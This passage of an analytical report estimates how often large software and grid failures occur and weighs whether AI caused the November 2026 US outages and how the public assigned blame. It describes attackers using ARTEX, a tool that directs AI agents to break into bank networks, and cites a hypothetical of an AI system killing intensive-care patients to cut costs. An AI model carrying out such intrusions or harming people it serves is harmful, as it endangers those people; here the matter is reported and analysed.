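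The next three cases are clearly software failures. At Knight Capital, staff installed new trading code on seven of eight servers, and the old code on the eighth sent millions of unintended orders. TSB's customer records reached its new platform intact, but the platform failed, and regulators later found that normal service did not return until December. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand. Banks coped fairly well with the CrowdStrike outage. Zonebourse's *JPMorgan déclare que la majorité des distributeurs automatiques de billets fonctionnent normalement* reports that affected JPMorgan branches stayed open and customers used cash machines or had tellers process transactions manually.

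The Iberian blackout was the largest of the recent cases and had the least to do with digital systems. Investigators found no sign of the cyberattack that some people suspected in the first hours. An expert panel of European grid operators described a chain reaction in which high voltage made generators disconnect, which pushed the voltage even higher. The blackout probably meets the threshold, because a large minority of Spanish customers still had no power around midnight, almost 12 hours after it began.

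### Beyond the famous cases

Official records are better for counting failures than a list of famous ones, because people remember the failures that were large or strange. In March 2025 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee published figures from nine large banks and building societies, which had 158 IT failures and at least 803 hours of disruption between January 2023 and February 2025. That is about six failures a month, averaging five hours each. Failures at individual banks are very common, but nearly all of them are too short and too small to matter for this report's question.

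Some failures affect a lot of equipment, but the public hardly remembers them. Pisharody reports in *Chase Bank déclare avoir résolu le problème* that an internal technical fault stopped most of Chase's more than 16,000 cash machines from working in September 2023. Customers could still pay with their debit cards and use other banks' machines. Reports on the outage-tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 900.

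For power grids, the Task Force compared the 2003 blackout with earlier ones in North America. The 1965 Northeast blackout affected 30 million people for up to 13 hours, the 1977 New York blackout affected 9 million for up to 26 hours, and a western blackout in August 1996 affected 7.5 million for up to nine hours. The 1965 blackout began when a protective relay, an automatic switch, disconnected a line at a setting that the operators didn't know about. The 1977 blackout began with lightning, and the 1996 one with lines sagging into trees. Of these three, only the 1965 blackout might meet the threshold. But lowering the threshold from 10 million people to 5 million would add the 1977 blackout, so the count depends on a fairly arbitrary choice.

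Weather has caused most of the large US failures since 2003. Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Hurricane Irma in 2017 and the Texas freeze of 2021 each cut off electricity to more than 10 million people, many of them for days. Including the 2003 blackout, at least four US failures exceeded the threshold in the 24 years from 2003 to 2026, and software contributed significantly to only one of them.

One payment outage has come close to a failure of this kind. In July 2022, a faulty network change at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, cut off more than 12 million customers and disabled the country's main debit card network for most of a day. Many Canadians could still use credit cards or cash, so whether they had lost "the ability to pay" is debatable. JPMorgan's outage in November 2026 was shorter, and Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that transactions were posting normally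 by the evening.

The frequency of smaller outages can also help estimate the frequency of large ones, if the statistical model is right. The Task Force noted that widespread grid failures are rare but happen more often than a normal distribution would predict. Under a normal distribution, an outage ten times the usual size would almost never happen. Blackouts follow something closer to a power law, in which the number of outages above a given size falls by a fixed factor with each tenfold increase in size. Suppose that outages affecting at least a million people happen once a year. One affecting at least 10 million would then happen about every ten years if that factor is ten, or about every 30 years if it is 30. Data on small outages rarely give a precise enough estimate of the factor to distinguish between these two cases.

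### From a count to a yearly chance

If failures happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance of none in *T* years is exp(−*rT*), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*rT*).

A generous count of large software failures in wealthy countries since 2003 includes two, the Northeast blackout and the Rogers outage. Two in 24 years is about 0.083 a year, which implies an 8% chance of at least one in any given year and 22% over three years. A more thorough search, especially outside the English-language press, might add one or two more. Four events would double the rate and raise the yearly chance to about 15%.

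A strict count includes neither case and leaves zero events, though the true rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate *r* at which *n* years would pass without an event only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *r* = −ln(0.05)/*n*, or almost exactly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For 24 years without an event, the bound is 0.125 events a year.

Widespread use of generative AI is much more recent. If we count from 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, four years have passed without an AI-caused failure, and the upper bound on the rate is 3/4, or 0.75 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the following year would be 53%.

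| What to count | Events | Years | Rate per year | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US failures over the threshold, any cause | At least 4 | 24 | 0.17 or more | 15% or more |
| Wealthy countries, software arguably a main cause | 2 | 24 | 0.083 | 8% |
| Wealthy countries, software clearly at the root | 0 | 24 | Up to 0.125 | Up to 12% |
| Wealthy countries, AI the established cause | 0 | 4 | Up to 0.75 | Up to 53% |

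The last row is an upper bound, not a forecast. Four years is too short a record to rule out a high rate, but a rate of 0.01 a year fits the same record even better, since it would produce four years without such a failure 96% of the time. The record therefore doesn't justify quoting 53% as the risk, or concluding that AI won't cause a disaster because it hasn't caused one yet.

The table also shows how much the estimate depends on the reference class, the set of past events that a forecaster treats as similar to the future one. All four rows describe large failures, but their highest figures range from 8% to 53%. The second row seems the most useful baseline because it is close enough to the claim to be relevant and covers more than twenty years, although a rate based on two debatable events is still very uncertain.

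### What AI incident databases record

Two public collections of AI incidents seem like obvious places to find what share of failures AI causes. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, relies on people to submit news reports and on editors to check them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds incidents by automatically scanning news articles.

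In finance, both collections mostly contain fraud, such as scams with cloned voices and faces, along with complaints about unfair credit decisions. Energy has far fewer entries, but that doesn't show that AI is safer in power grids than in banks. Journalists like to report on victims of deepfake scams, whereas a utility that buys expensive reserve power because of a bad AI forecast has no reason to tell anyone. Press interest in AI also rose steeply after 2022, so the growing number of entries partly reflects growing coverage.

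Their definitions are also broad. The AI Incident Database includes the 2010 flash crash, although the selling algorithm followed a fixed rule and did not learn from data. Neither collection is organised by how many people lost a service and for how long, which a count of large failures requires. They are useful for finding cases to investigate, but dividing their entries by the number of years doesn't give a meaningful rate.

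The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has better figures on fraud. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that more than 22,000 complaints to the bureau in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion, of which the FBI could tie $632 million, or about 7%, to AI. The bureau thinks its AI figures may be too low, since victims often can't tell whether AI was used. The 7% is a poor estimate of AI's share of outages, because AI helps scammers by making their lies more convincing, which has little to do with how a payment network or a grid fails.

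### The South Korean bank attacks

The closest case so far to an AI-assisted attack on a country's banks took place in South Korea in late September and early October 2026. Seven financial firms reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89. The stolen information included names, contact details, incomes and loan limits.

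The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool that directs AI agents to test a network's defences, mostly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker's identity and the full extent of the breaches remained unconfirmed. According to CrowdStrike, a person directed the tools, probably for money, although Digital Trends attributed the attacks to "rogue AI agents". The case therefore fits only the wider reading of "AI-caused".

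The attacks were far below the threshold. The number of people affected was about 150 times too small, and they lost privacy rather than access to their money. Experts in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) said the damage was limited because the attacker got into less secure supporting systems rather than the banks' core systems. South Korea's chief financial regulator saw no sign that the leaked data could be used directly for unauthorised payments, though he warned of follow-up scams.

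Whether AI was necessary is less clear. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, said that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan attacks on this scale, which is a good argument that AI at least made the campaign larger and faster. But the firms lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026), so a patient human might have broken into some of them too.

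An earlier attack on South Korean banks disrupted service more, without using modern AI. KBS World's *Tres bancos surcoreanos reciben ataques DDoS* reports that attacks in 2013 caused serious computer outages at several companies and institutions, including commercial banks. After the banks improved their defences, similar attacks in 2020 caused, at worst, 40 minutes of intermittent delays at one online bank. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a bad attack can make the next one less harmful. Hwang Suk-jin, another of the experts The Korea Times cited, warned however that the 2026 breaches might have been a test for something larger. That is possible, but it is a guess, because the police have not identified the attacker.

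### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing tool, since at least August against organisations in finance, energy, healthcare, telecommunications and other sectors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the bureau thinks the tool lets small groups run several campaigns at once and people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. Some attackers gained privileged access to a network in under three hours, though IBTimes Australia notes that this was the fastest case, not the average.

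The effects are harder to establish than the speed. One campaign affected customers of ConnectWise, a US company whose software other firms use to manage their computers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the campaign gave attackers access to the systems of more than 2,250 customer organisations. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) says the figure refers to attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. The campaign could enter a database as one incident or as thousands, depending on which account is right and what counts as an incident. Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet by early November, but nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

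Neither the Korean campaign nor the ConnectWise one cut off electricity, water or payments. They matter for a base rate because of what they imply about the number of future attacks. The yearly rate of large failures from attacks is the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each attempt causes a large failure. As a made-up example, 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, give a rate of 0.01. If cheap AI tools raise the number of attempts tenfold, the rate rises to 0.1. If banks and utilities respond by halving the chance that each attempt causes a large failure, the rate falls to 0.05.

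ARTEX has very probably raised the number of attempts. Its original developer took it down in October, but copies still circulate. There is much less evidence on the other factor, the chance that an attempt ends in a large failure. Most people who break into banks want money, and they can sell customer data, whereas a national payments outage earns them nothing unless someone pays a ransom to end it. A hostile government or an extremist group would have different motives, and data from criminal campaigns is of little use for predicting what either would do.

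### How much AI would have to add

The baseline rate of large software failures in wealthy countries is about 0.083 a year. If AI multiplies that rate by *k*, it adds (*k* − 1) × 0.083 failures a year. These count as AI-caused under the wider reading because they would not have happened without AI.

If AI makes such failures 50% more common (*k* = 1.5), the AI-caused rate is about 0.042 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is 4%. If AI triples their frequency, the rate is about 0.17 and the chance is 15%. These figures slightly understate the risk if AI also prevents some failures, for example by catching faults before they reach customers. AI could then cause one failure and prevent another without changing the total, and the public would know only about the one it caused.

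A multiplier between 1.5 and 3 seems reasonable for 2027, given how quickly attackers took up ARTEX and how many hurried changes companies are now making to their software. This is a judgement that past data can't confirm. That range implies about a 4% to 15% chance of an AI-caused failure over the threshold somewhere in the wealthy countries within a year. For the United States alone, which had one of the two baseline events, the chance is about 2% to 8%. All these figures should be lower under the narrow reading, which leaves out attacks and hurried patches.

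The industry insiders who told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months are far more pessimistic. If "expect" means at least an even chance within a year, their forecast implies a rate of at least 0.69 a year, since 1 − exp(−0.69) is 50%. AI would have to make large software failures about nine times as common to produce that rate. The past four years don't quite rule out a rate of 0.69, which is just under the upper bound of 0.75. But if the rate had been constant at that level, there would have been only a 6% chance of no event in those years.

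The insiders can reply that the rate hasn't been constant, and that models able to attack infrastructure only appeared in 2026. They may also mean something smaller than a failure affecting 10 million people for 12 hours. If they count a one-hour outage or a large data theft as a major event, their forecast is much more plausible but much less relevant to whether the public turns against AI.

### When the rate is rising

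Because the use of AI is growing rapidly, past years without a failure are weaker evidence about the current rate. Suppose the rate of AI-caused failures has doubled every year and reached *r* in 2026. The rate would have been *r*/2 in 2025, *r*/4 in 2024 and *r*/8 in 2023, so the four years provide only as much evidence as 1.9 years at the 2026 rate. The upper bound on the 2026 rate rises from 0.75 to 1.6 failures a year, which rules out very little.

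The forecast also depends on whether the rate grows. A steady rate of 0.04 events a year gives an 11% chance of at least one event in three years, but a rate that starts at 0.04 and doubles each year gives a 24% chance.

But wider use doesn't have to mean more failures. The Task Force warned in 2004 that utilities were running the grid closer to its limits and that large blackouts would become more frequent without effective countermeasures. The United States then made reliability standards mandatory, as the Task Force had urged, and North America hasn't had a cascading blackout as large as the 2003 one since. Forecasts that AI disasters will increase with AI use should allow for a similar response, although the new standards took years to arrive and AI tools are spreading in months.

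### Failures that share a cause

The formulas assume that failures are independent. Banks and utilities that share suppliers can fail together, and years of records may not show this risk. If 100 banks each have a 1% chance of a long outage in a given year, and the outages are independent, about one bank fails each year and there is practically no chance that 20 fail at once. If all 100 instead depend on one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing each year, each bank is as reliable as before, but about once a century they all fail on the same day. There is a 79% chance that 24 years of records would contain no such day.

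CrowdStrike's update showed that one fault can disable computers in many industries at once. AI could cause a similar failure if many banks used the same model to write or approve their software. This resembles Danielsson's worry about banks that trade on the same few models. In *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026), the software executive Micah Manzano says that airlines, banks and government agencies already rely on the same handful of cloud, identity and security suppliers. Past outages at single banks are therefore a weak guide to the risk of a large AI-caused failure, which is a reason to put more weight on the upper half of the 4% to 15% range.

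### Failures whose cause stays hidden

A bank can keep quiet about AI's part in an outage, even one that affects 10 million people and so can't be hidden. Eugene-Patrice Nkomba, a technology consultant whom Sunnucks interviewed, said that people outside a company usually can't know whether AI contributed, since few companies reveal whether they used it on the code that failed. If the public learns of AI's role in only half of the failures it causes, four years without a known case provide only as much evidence as two years with full disclosure, and the upper bound doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 failures a year.

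This correction is smaller than it looks for large failures, because few since 2023 could have had a hidden AI cause. The most obvious candidate is the Iberian blackout, which investigators have attributed to other causes. The correction matters more for the many smaller outages, which researchers might otherwise use to track how the share caused by AI is changing.

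## Finding out who gets the blame: the US outages of November 2026

People look for something to blame even when nobody outside a company can tell whether AI caused a failure. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, email, flights, bank payments, Apple's online services and a classified intelligence network failed in the United States. By the end of that week, AI was one of the main suspected causes.

None of these outages cut off power, water or payments for enough people, or for long enough, to meet the threshold for a large failure, so they are poor evidence on the first link. They are much better evidence on the third link, whether people blame AI. The failures came close together, and operators explained some in detail and others hardly at all, which makes it possible to compare where suspicion of AI grew and where it faded.

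### Six days of outages

Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and the workplace chat program Teams, failed first. Most users lost access to their mailboxes for 23 hours and 50 minutes, starting at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, though not all of them lost access, and users reported problems in more than 70 countries. The outage disrupted hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' surgeries and community health services. Some operations didn't go ahead, and some staff went back to paper records.

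Microsoft explained the outage in unusual detail. In July it had begun installing a fix on its gateway servers, which receive users' requests and pass them on. The fix contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under heavy load. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft rolled out the fix worldwide over several weeks and that it ran for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect because Microsoft mostly tested weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones.

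About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic had also moved onto the gateway that handles email, and roughly 14% of server capacity was already offline for an unrelated reason. When North American demand peaked, servers began to stop responding, and their traffic moved to the remaining servers, which then overloaded too. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes how engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and put it back. Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI".

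The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all flights from taking off. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start of the technical trouble at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time. The order to stop flights came at about 3:54 p.m. and ended at 8:15 p.m., according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. The ground stop therefore lasted about four hours and 20 minutes. Reports of "nearly five hours" include the time between the first fault and the order.

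According to the FAA's preliminary explanation, the network that carries its radar feeds and radio links was flooded with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and old equipment became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* reports that the FAA identified two possible sources, a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was doing maintenance. The contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre-optic cable when the router problems began, according to UA.News (2026). Controllers never lost radar and radio completely, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

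Published counts of cancelled flights range from 5,000 to more than 18,000, mostly because they cover different periods. WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026) reports 5,000 by 8 p.m. on Friday. By early Saturday the tracking site FlightAware had counted 9,132 for all of Friday, and the FAA later raised Friday's total to 12,462. Major airlines made 9,082 of those cancellations, so smaller carriers may account for much of the difference between the FAA's and FlightAware's counts. Another 3,374 cancellations by 6 a.m. on Saturday bring the total to about 15,800. Cancellations over the rest of the weekend could easily push it past 18,000, so the highest figure probably covers several days.

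The best figure for Friday alone is about 12,500 cancelled flights. The FAA cautions that airlines cancelled some of those for other reasons, so the ground stop caused fewer. Airlines had already delayed nearly 7,000 flights on Thursday. The aviation data company Cirium estimated that more than 1.5 million passengers were booked on flights due to leave US airports after 4 p.m. on Friday, though some of them will have flown late that evening.

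On Monday 16 November a fault at JPMorgan Chase disrupted online banking and payments for hours. Complaints about Chase on the site Downdetector peaked at about 4,810. Bank of America drew more than 2,000 complaints and Wells Fargo more than 1,000. The number of customers affected must have been far higher than the number who complained.

Much of the trouble at other banks may have come from Chase, although several banks appeared to have failed at once. In *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank had delays on transactions involving Chase. Customers of one bank can also notice a fault at another through Zelle, a service for instant transfers between banks. Chase blamed a software bug in systems on its own premises, and an FBI official traced the fault to a software release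 from earlier that day.

United Airlines' check-in system failed separately that Monday, though Sunnucks dates the failure to Tuesday. The airline said it fixed the problem quickly, with only a handful of delays. On Tuesday 17 November the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, lost NSANet, its internal network for classified information. The agency attributed the disruption to scheduled maintenance and said its most important work continued. Apple's iCloud storage and Apple Pay failed the same day, and Apple blamed an "internal update".

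### How AI became a suspect

Within hours of the ground stop, before anyone had explained it, people speculated that the cause was SMART, an AI tool for planning air traffic that the FAA had recently started to introduce. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied this on social media while the ground stop was still in force. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that day that investigators had found no sign that an attack or an AI system acting on its own had caused the router fault, but were still considering both. Financial Express' *US FAA ground stop* quotes him as saying that the failure appeared to be "mechanically driven".

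A different rumour was spreading at the same time. Posts on social media warned of a global cyberattack on 17 November, in which hackers would empty bank accounts, destroy financial records and shut down the internet for three months. Apple and the NSA did have outages that day. The National Weather Service also had one, lasting about 40 minutes during planned work on its network, which hardly anyone would have noticed in an ordinary week.

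Some people prepared for worse. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) describes panic buying, and shoppers in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies. Vice President JD Vance said on Fox News that friends had asked him whether to build a bunker or stock up on food and water, and that his answer was no, according to PJ Media's *DHS Secretary Mullin's Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling* (2026). This behaviour shows that people were afraid, but not what they were afraid of, because someone expecting a foreign cyberattack would buy the same supplies as someone expecting a rogue AI.

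Mullin made his best-known remark on Monday evening, in an interview with Fox News host Sean Hannity. Lichtenberg presents "I believe that it's the SI" as Mullin's own opinion ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). The longer quotations in PJ Media and in The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos Theory After Speaking to 'One Guy'* show that Mullin was repeating the words of a technology industry contact he wouldn't name. He then mildly endorsed the theory, saying it "kind of makes sense to me", but didn't claim that his department had found any evidence for it.

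The contact's theory was that programs which write code and repair themselves set off changes elsewhere, until older systems can't keep up. Mullin named no such program at any of the affected organisations. His "98 percent certainty" was that there had been no cyberattack, not that AI was the cause, and IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) notes that he didn't explain how he arrived at the figure. He also passed on the view of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, that the incidents were "all individually unrelated", which fits badly with one AI explanation for all of them. On Tuesday he gave reporters a vaguer version, that new technology had overwhelmed very old computers, which describes the FAA's router trouble quite well but doesn't require AI.

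The headline on Lichtenberg's article in Fortune went further than Mullin had. It said the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI", which no official had said. The article itself reports that the FAA, Microsoft and Chase had each given another explanation, and that Mullin was nearly certain there was no cyberattack, but people who saw only the headline would not have learned this.

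Gary Marcus, the AI industry critic who had predicted a backlash without a disaster, welcomed Mullin's remark as a turning point. Marcus, who had been stuck in Newark for almost 48 hours, partly because of the ground stop, told Fortune that he shared the contact's intuition and added, "I doubt we are getting full candor for these incidents". He suggested that outside researchers might find more in public logs, but he had no better evidence than Mullin.

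Other people treated the AI theory as an excuse. The Daily Beast introduced its story with "Let's blame the bots". Comic Sands' *Homeland Security Secretary Ripped After Offering Up Bizarre AI Theory* reports that many people mocked Mullin online, and the site pointed to staff cuts under Trump and general incompetence. Comic Sands is an entertainment site with an obvious political slant, so this is weak evidence of what the public thought. But it suggests that people who distrust an official may reject his attempt to blame AI, even if they dislike AI as much as he seems to.

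### The patching explanation

A more serious account appeared on 18 November, when the Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused the outages. The Sun relied on three unnamed people familiar with private conversations, and The Next Web, which repeated the story, said it hadn't verified it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*).

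Under the proposed mechanism, a bank or software company runs an AI model over its code and finds far more security flaws than human reviewers would have. Attackers have similar models, so the company has to assume they will soon find the same flaws. Publishing a patch makes this more urgent, because it shows attackers where to look in systems that haven't installed it. Staff therefore install many changes at once and test each one less. Eventually a change breaks another program that depends on the old code, or the volume of changes overwhelms the system.

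Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. On 10 November, two days before its outage, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,200 other flaws, according to UNN's *Artificial intelligence may have indirectly triggered a series of large-scale IT outages* (2026). If each fix has the same small chance of breaking something, eight times as many fixes should cause about eight times as many breakages. If rushed testing also doubles that chance, breakages rise about sixteenfold. The true increase is probably smaller, since Microsoft releases fixes in bundles and no bank uses every product they cover.

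Banks have felt this pressure. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He expects the problem to peak and then decline as companies work through the flaws in their older software. If he is right, outages of this kind are a temporary side effect of making systems safer, and the base rate should eventually fall again.

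A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". This comes from a named office, so it is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, but it may not be independent of the Washington Sun's story, since the senator's staff could have heard the same private briefings. UNN summarized the story more cautiously than most, reporting that the banks and the NSA had called patching *one possible* cause.

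The public explanations from Chase and the NSA are consistent with the patching account but don't confirm it. A security patch is a kind of software release, and installing one is a kind of scheduled maintenance, so Chase, the FBI official, the NSA and the senator's office could all be right. But Chase might equally have released an ordinary new feature that Monday. It seems somewhat more likely than not that security patches were involved in both outages. It is harder to establish whether AI caused the outages, because outsiders don't know what the staff would have done if no AI had found the flaws.

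The patching account is weakest as an explanation for the whole week. Mathis summarises the Washington Sun as reporting that experts traced most of the failures to fixes for flaws that AI had found. That doesn't fit the two largest failures. The ground stop followed work on cables and routers, and Microsoft installed its faulty fix gradually over several weeks, which doesn't suggest a rush. In the better-explained outages, somebody had changed the system, though not always recently. As the software executive Micah Manzano told Sunnucks, most major outages begin with an internal change, and that was true long before AI could find flaws.

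### Classifying the causes

None of the outages is publicly known to have been caused by AI under the narrow definition. Two might count as AI-caused under the wider definition, which includes outages caused by hurried patches for flaws that AI found.

| Outage | Operator's explanation | Narrow reading | Wider reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | Defect in a July fix, extra traffic, missing capacity | No | No, unless the July fix was a rushed response to an AI-found flaw |
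| US flights, 13 November | Data flood during work on an old network | No | No |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | No evidence | Possibly, through a hurried patch |
| United Airlines, 16 November | "Technology-related issue" | Unknown | Unknown |
| NSA, 17 November | Scheduled maintenance | No evidence | Possibly, through a hurried patch |
| Apple, 17 November | "Internal update" | Unknown | Unknown |

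The "No" entries for Microsoft and the FAA rest mainly on the operators' own accounts. Both are detailed enough that a false one would be risky to publish. Microsoft gave its customers a timeline of the failure, and the FBI joined the FAA's technical investigation. But the FAA's account was still preliminary on 17 November, when investigators hadn't decided whether the router, its installation or the old network around it was at fault. Later press reports attributed the outage to a single faulty router in Arkansas.

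### Why AI drew more blame for some outages than for others

The amount of detail in an explanation seems to have mattered more than its speed. Microsoft and the FAA both denied an attack within hours, but that alone persuaded few doubters. Bri Frost of the security training company Cloud Range told Sunnucks that the first statement after an outage nearly always denies a cyberattack, usually before the investigation is finished, and that this reduces trust even if the denial proves correct. The later explanations were harder to dismiss because they named specific sites, dates and faulty parts. By 18 November, Warner's office was linking botched patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks, which had published only brief explanations, but not to those at Microsoft or the FAA. However, patches may really have caused the NSA and bank outages, so this comparison alone can't show that detail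 made the difference.

Blame also depends on whether people can identify a specific AI system. People suspected SMART on the first evening because it was new, had a name, and belonged to the agency whose systems had failed. Nobody could point to a comparable AI product at Chase, so people blamed AI more generally for that outage. People would blame an AI agent that a bank had advertised to its customers much more easily than an AI tool that had written a faulty line of code months earlier.

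Most infrastructure is also old enough that people can blame its age when it fails. A 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office found that the FAA classed 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems as unsustainable. The previous nationwide ground stop, in January 2023, happened after contract workers accidentally deleted files. Anyone who doubted that AI was to blame therefore had another explanation that was familiar and largely correct. Many banks and utilities run old systems too, so people could easily remember an AI error at one of them as a failure of neglected equipment.

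Finally, each explanation served somebody's interests. Duffy blamed an ageing network and asked Congress for more money to replace it. The patching explanation lets a bank present its botched update as a side effect of a threat that other companies created. Nikesh Arora, who said that some of the outages came from "a deluge of patches", runs Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Marcus has warned about AI for years, and the Guardian column that Obsolete excerpted used the outages to argue for a freeze on frontier AI development. These interests don't make the explanations wrong, but they help predict which ones people will keep repeating after the outages leave the news.

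In November no powerful organisation had a strong interest in proving that a particular AI product had failed. That could change in a larger failure. If a bank's AI agent wiped customer balances, the bank would have strong reason to blame the company that supplied the model, and the supplier would blame the way the bank had set it up. A lawsuit between them would keep AI in the news for years, whichever side won. This is conjecture, but the third link could be stronger in a real AI-caused disaster than it was in November.

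### Whether real events are too ambiguous to be warning shots

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US to campaign for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, had argued 18 months earlier that disasters won't persuade people by themselves. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) writes that after a smaller AI disaster, people would usually be confused, blame the wrong cause or come to accept such events as ordinary.

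Her example is an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. News of the deaths would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a bad software update, and lawyers would look for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the cause, many people would have made up their minds or lost interest. Even those who accepted the finding might draw a different lesson, and the country could end up debating end-of-life care.

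Elmore thinks a warning shot works only under three conditions. The event must give people information that they already know would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action. They must be able to recognise that information quickly, and it must point to an appropriate next step. She concludes that most of the work has to happen before the event, by teaching people what it would mean. That conclusion suits her because she runs a campaign, but her argument doesn't depend on her motives.

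The writer Gwern Branwen makes a related point, which a commenter quoted under Elmore's essay. He says a warning shot is a conclusion that people reach, not a fact they observe. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so one person sees proof of danger and another sees a minor bug, already fixed. People who promise to take a risk seriously once there is a warning shot may never agree that there has been one.

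Much of what happened in November fits Elmore's description. Within a week, the suggested causes included routers, old equipment, foreign hackers, self-repairing AI, hurried patches, staff cuts and coincidence. There were also signs of normalisation. Asked about the outages on 17 November, President Trump said, "It's life". The journalist John Herrman called them a "lumpy coincidence" in New York magazine and expected such failures to become routine. The panic buying suggests otherwise, since people don't usually stock up for something they consider normal.

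Of her three conditions, the first was closer to being met than when she wrote, because after the warnings of the summer and autumn many people already expected AI to break things. The second was far from met, because even specialists couldn't tell whether AI had been involved. The third wasn't met either, because the next step could be to freeze AI development, test patches more slowly, replace the FAA's network or buy a generator, depending on whom people believed.

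But the November outages tested only part of her argument, which was about disasters that AI really causes. If AI had nothing to do with the ground stop, the public was right to blame a router and didn't miss a warning about AI. The outages support her account of how messy public explanation is, but they can't show that people would miss the significance of a clear AI-caused disaster, because there wasn't one.

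They also count against one part of her example. Elmore imagined AI escaping blame while people accused the power supply or a software update. In November the main error was the opposite one, with people suspecting AI of causing a failure that began with a router. The clearest case is the headline of Tangermann's (2026) Futurism article, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. In the article itself, Tangermann describes people installing patches to protect their systems from AI-assisted hackers, and concedes there is "nuance" in how AI was involved. People can blame AI in this way without an AI-caused failure, so the third link can hold when the second has broken. Public anger at AI could then start much sooner than the base rates for AI-caused disasters suggest.

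This is a good reply to Elmore, but headlines and officials' remarks show which explanations people heard, not how many believed them. Not everyone who discussed AI's role blamed AI, either. Akash Thakur, a specialist in AI reliability, told Sunnucks that the outages "mostly" weren't about AI and that the real problem was weak infrastructure. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found the patching story partly reassuring, because it meant nobody was attacking.

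It also matters whether people blame AI in general or for a particular outage. Someone can agree with Warner that AI is "moving faster than our ability to manage its consequences" without deciding what broke at Chase. Almost no technical finding could refute such a general complaint, but it gives angry customers no product or company to turn against. Blaming AI for a particular outage gives them a definite target but is easier to refute. People who blamed SMART for the ground stop, for example, now have to account for the router in Arkansas. Elmore warned that each confusing episode would make people worry less about the next. A few false accusations against AI could have the same effect, because a bank whose AI agent really had failed could cite them to cast doubt on the accusation against it.

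## What earlier technology disasters did to public opinion

Even if people blame AI for a failure, their opinion of it still has to shift and stay shifted (the fourth link), and AI development has to change as a result (the fifth). People who expect both usually cite earlier disasters, most often Chernobyl or the Hindenburg. Testing those precedents requires looking at public opinion and the state of the industry before each accident, because a technology that was already failing would have declined anyway.

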